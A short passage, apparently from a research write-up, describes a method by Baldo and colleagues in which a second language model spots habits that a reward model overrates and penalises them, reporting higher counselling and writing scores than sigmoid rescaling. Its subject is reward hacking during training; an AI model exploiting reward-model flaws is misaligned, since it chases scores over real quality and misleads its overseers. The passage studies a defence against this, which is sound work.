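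Baldo and colleagues raised the peak score and delayed the decline. Every five steps, a second language model read a sample of responses, looked for habits that the reward model seemed to overrate, and wrote penalties for them. A judge then subtracted 0.5 from the reward for each penalised habit in a response. The best counselling score rose from 3.69 to 3.92 and the best writing score from 58.9 to 62.1. The penalties can move a response that the reward model overrates below one that it underrates, whereas a sigmoid only rescales the rewards without changing their order.
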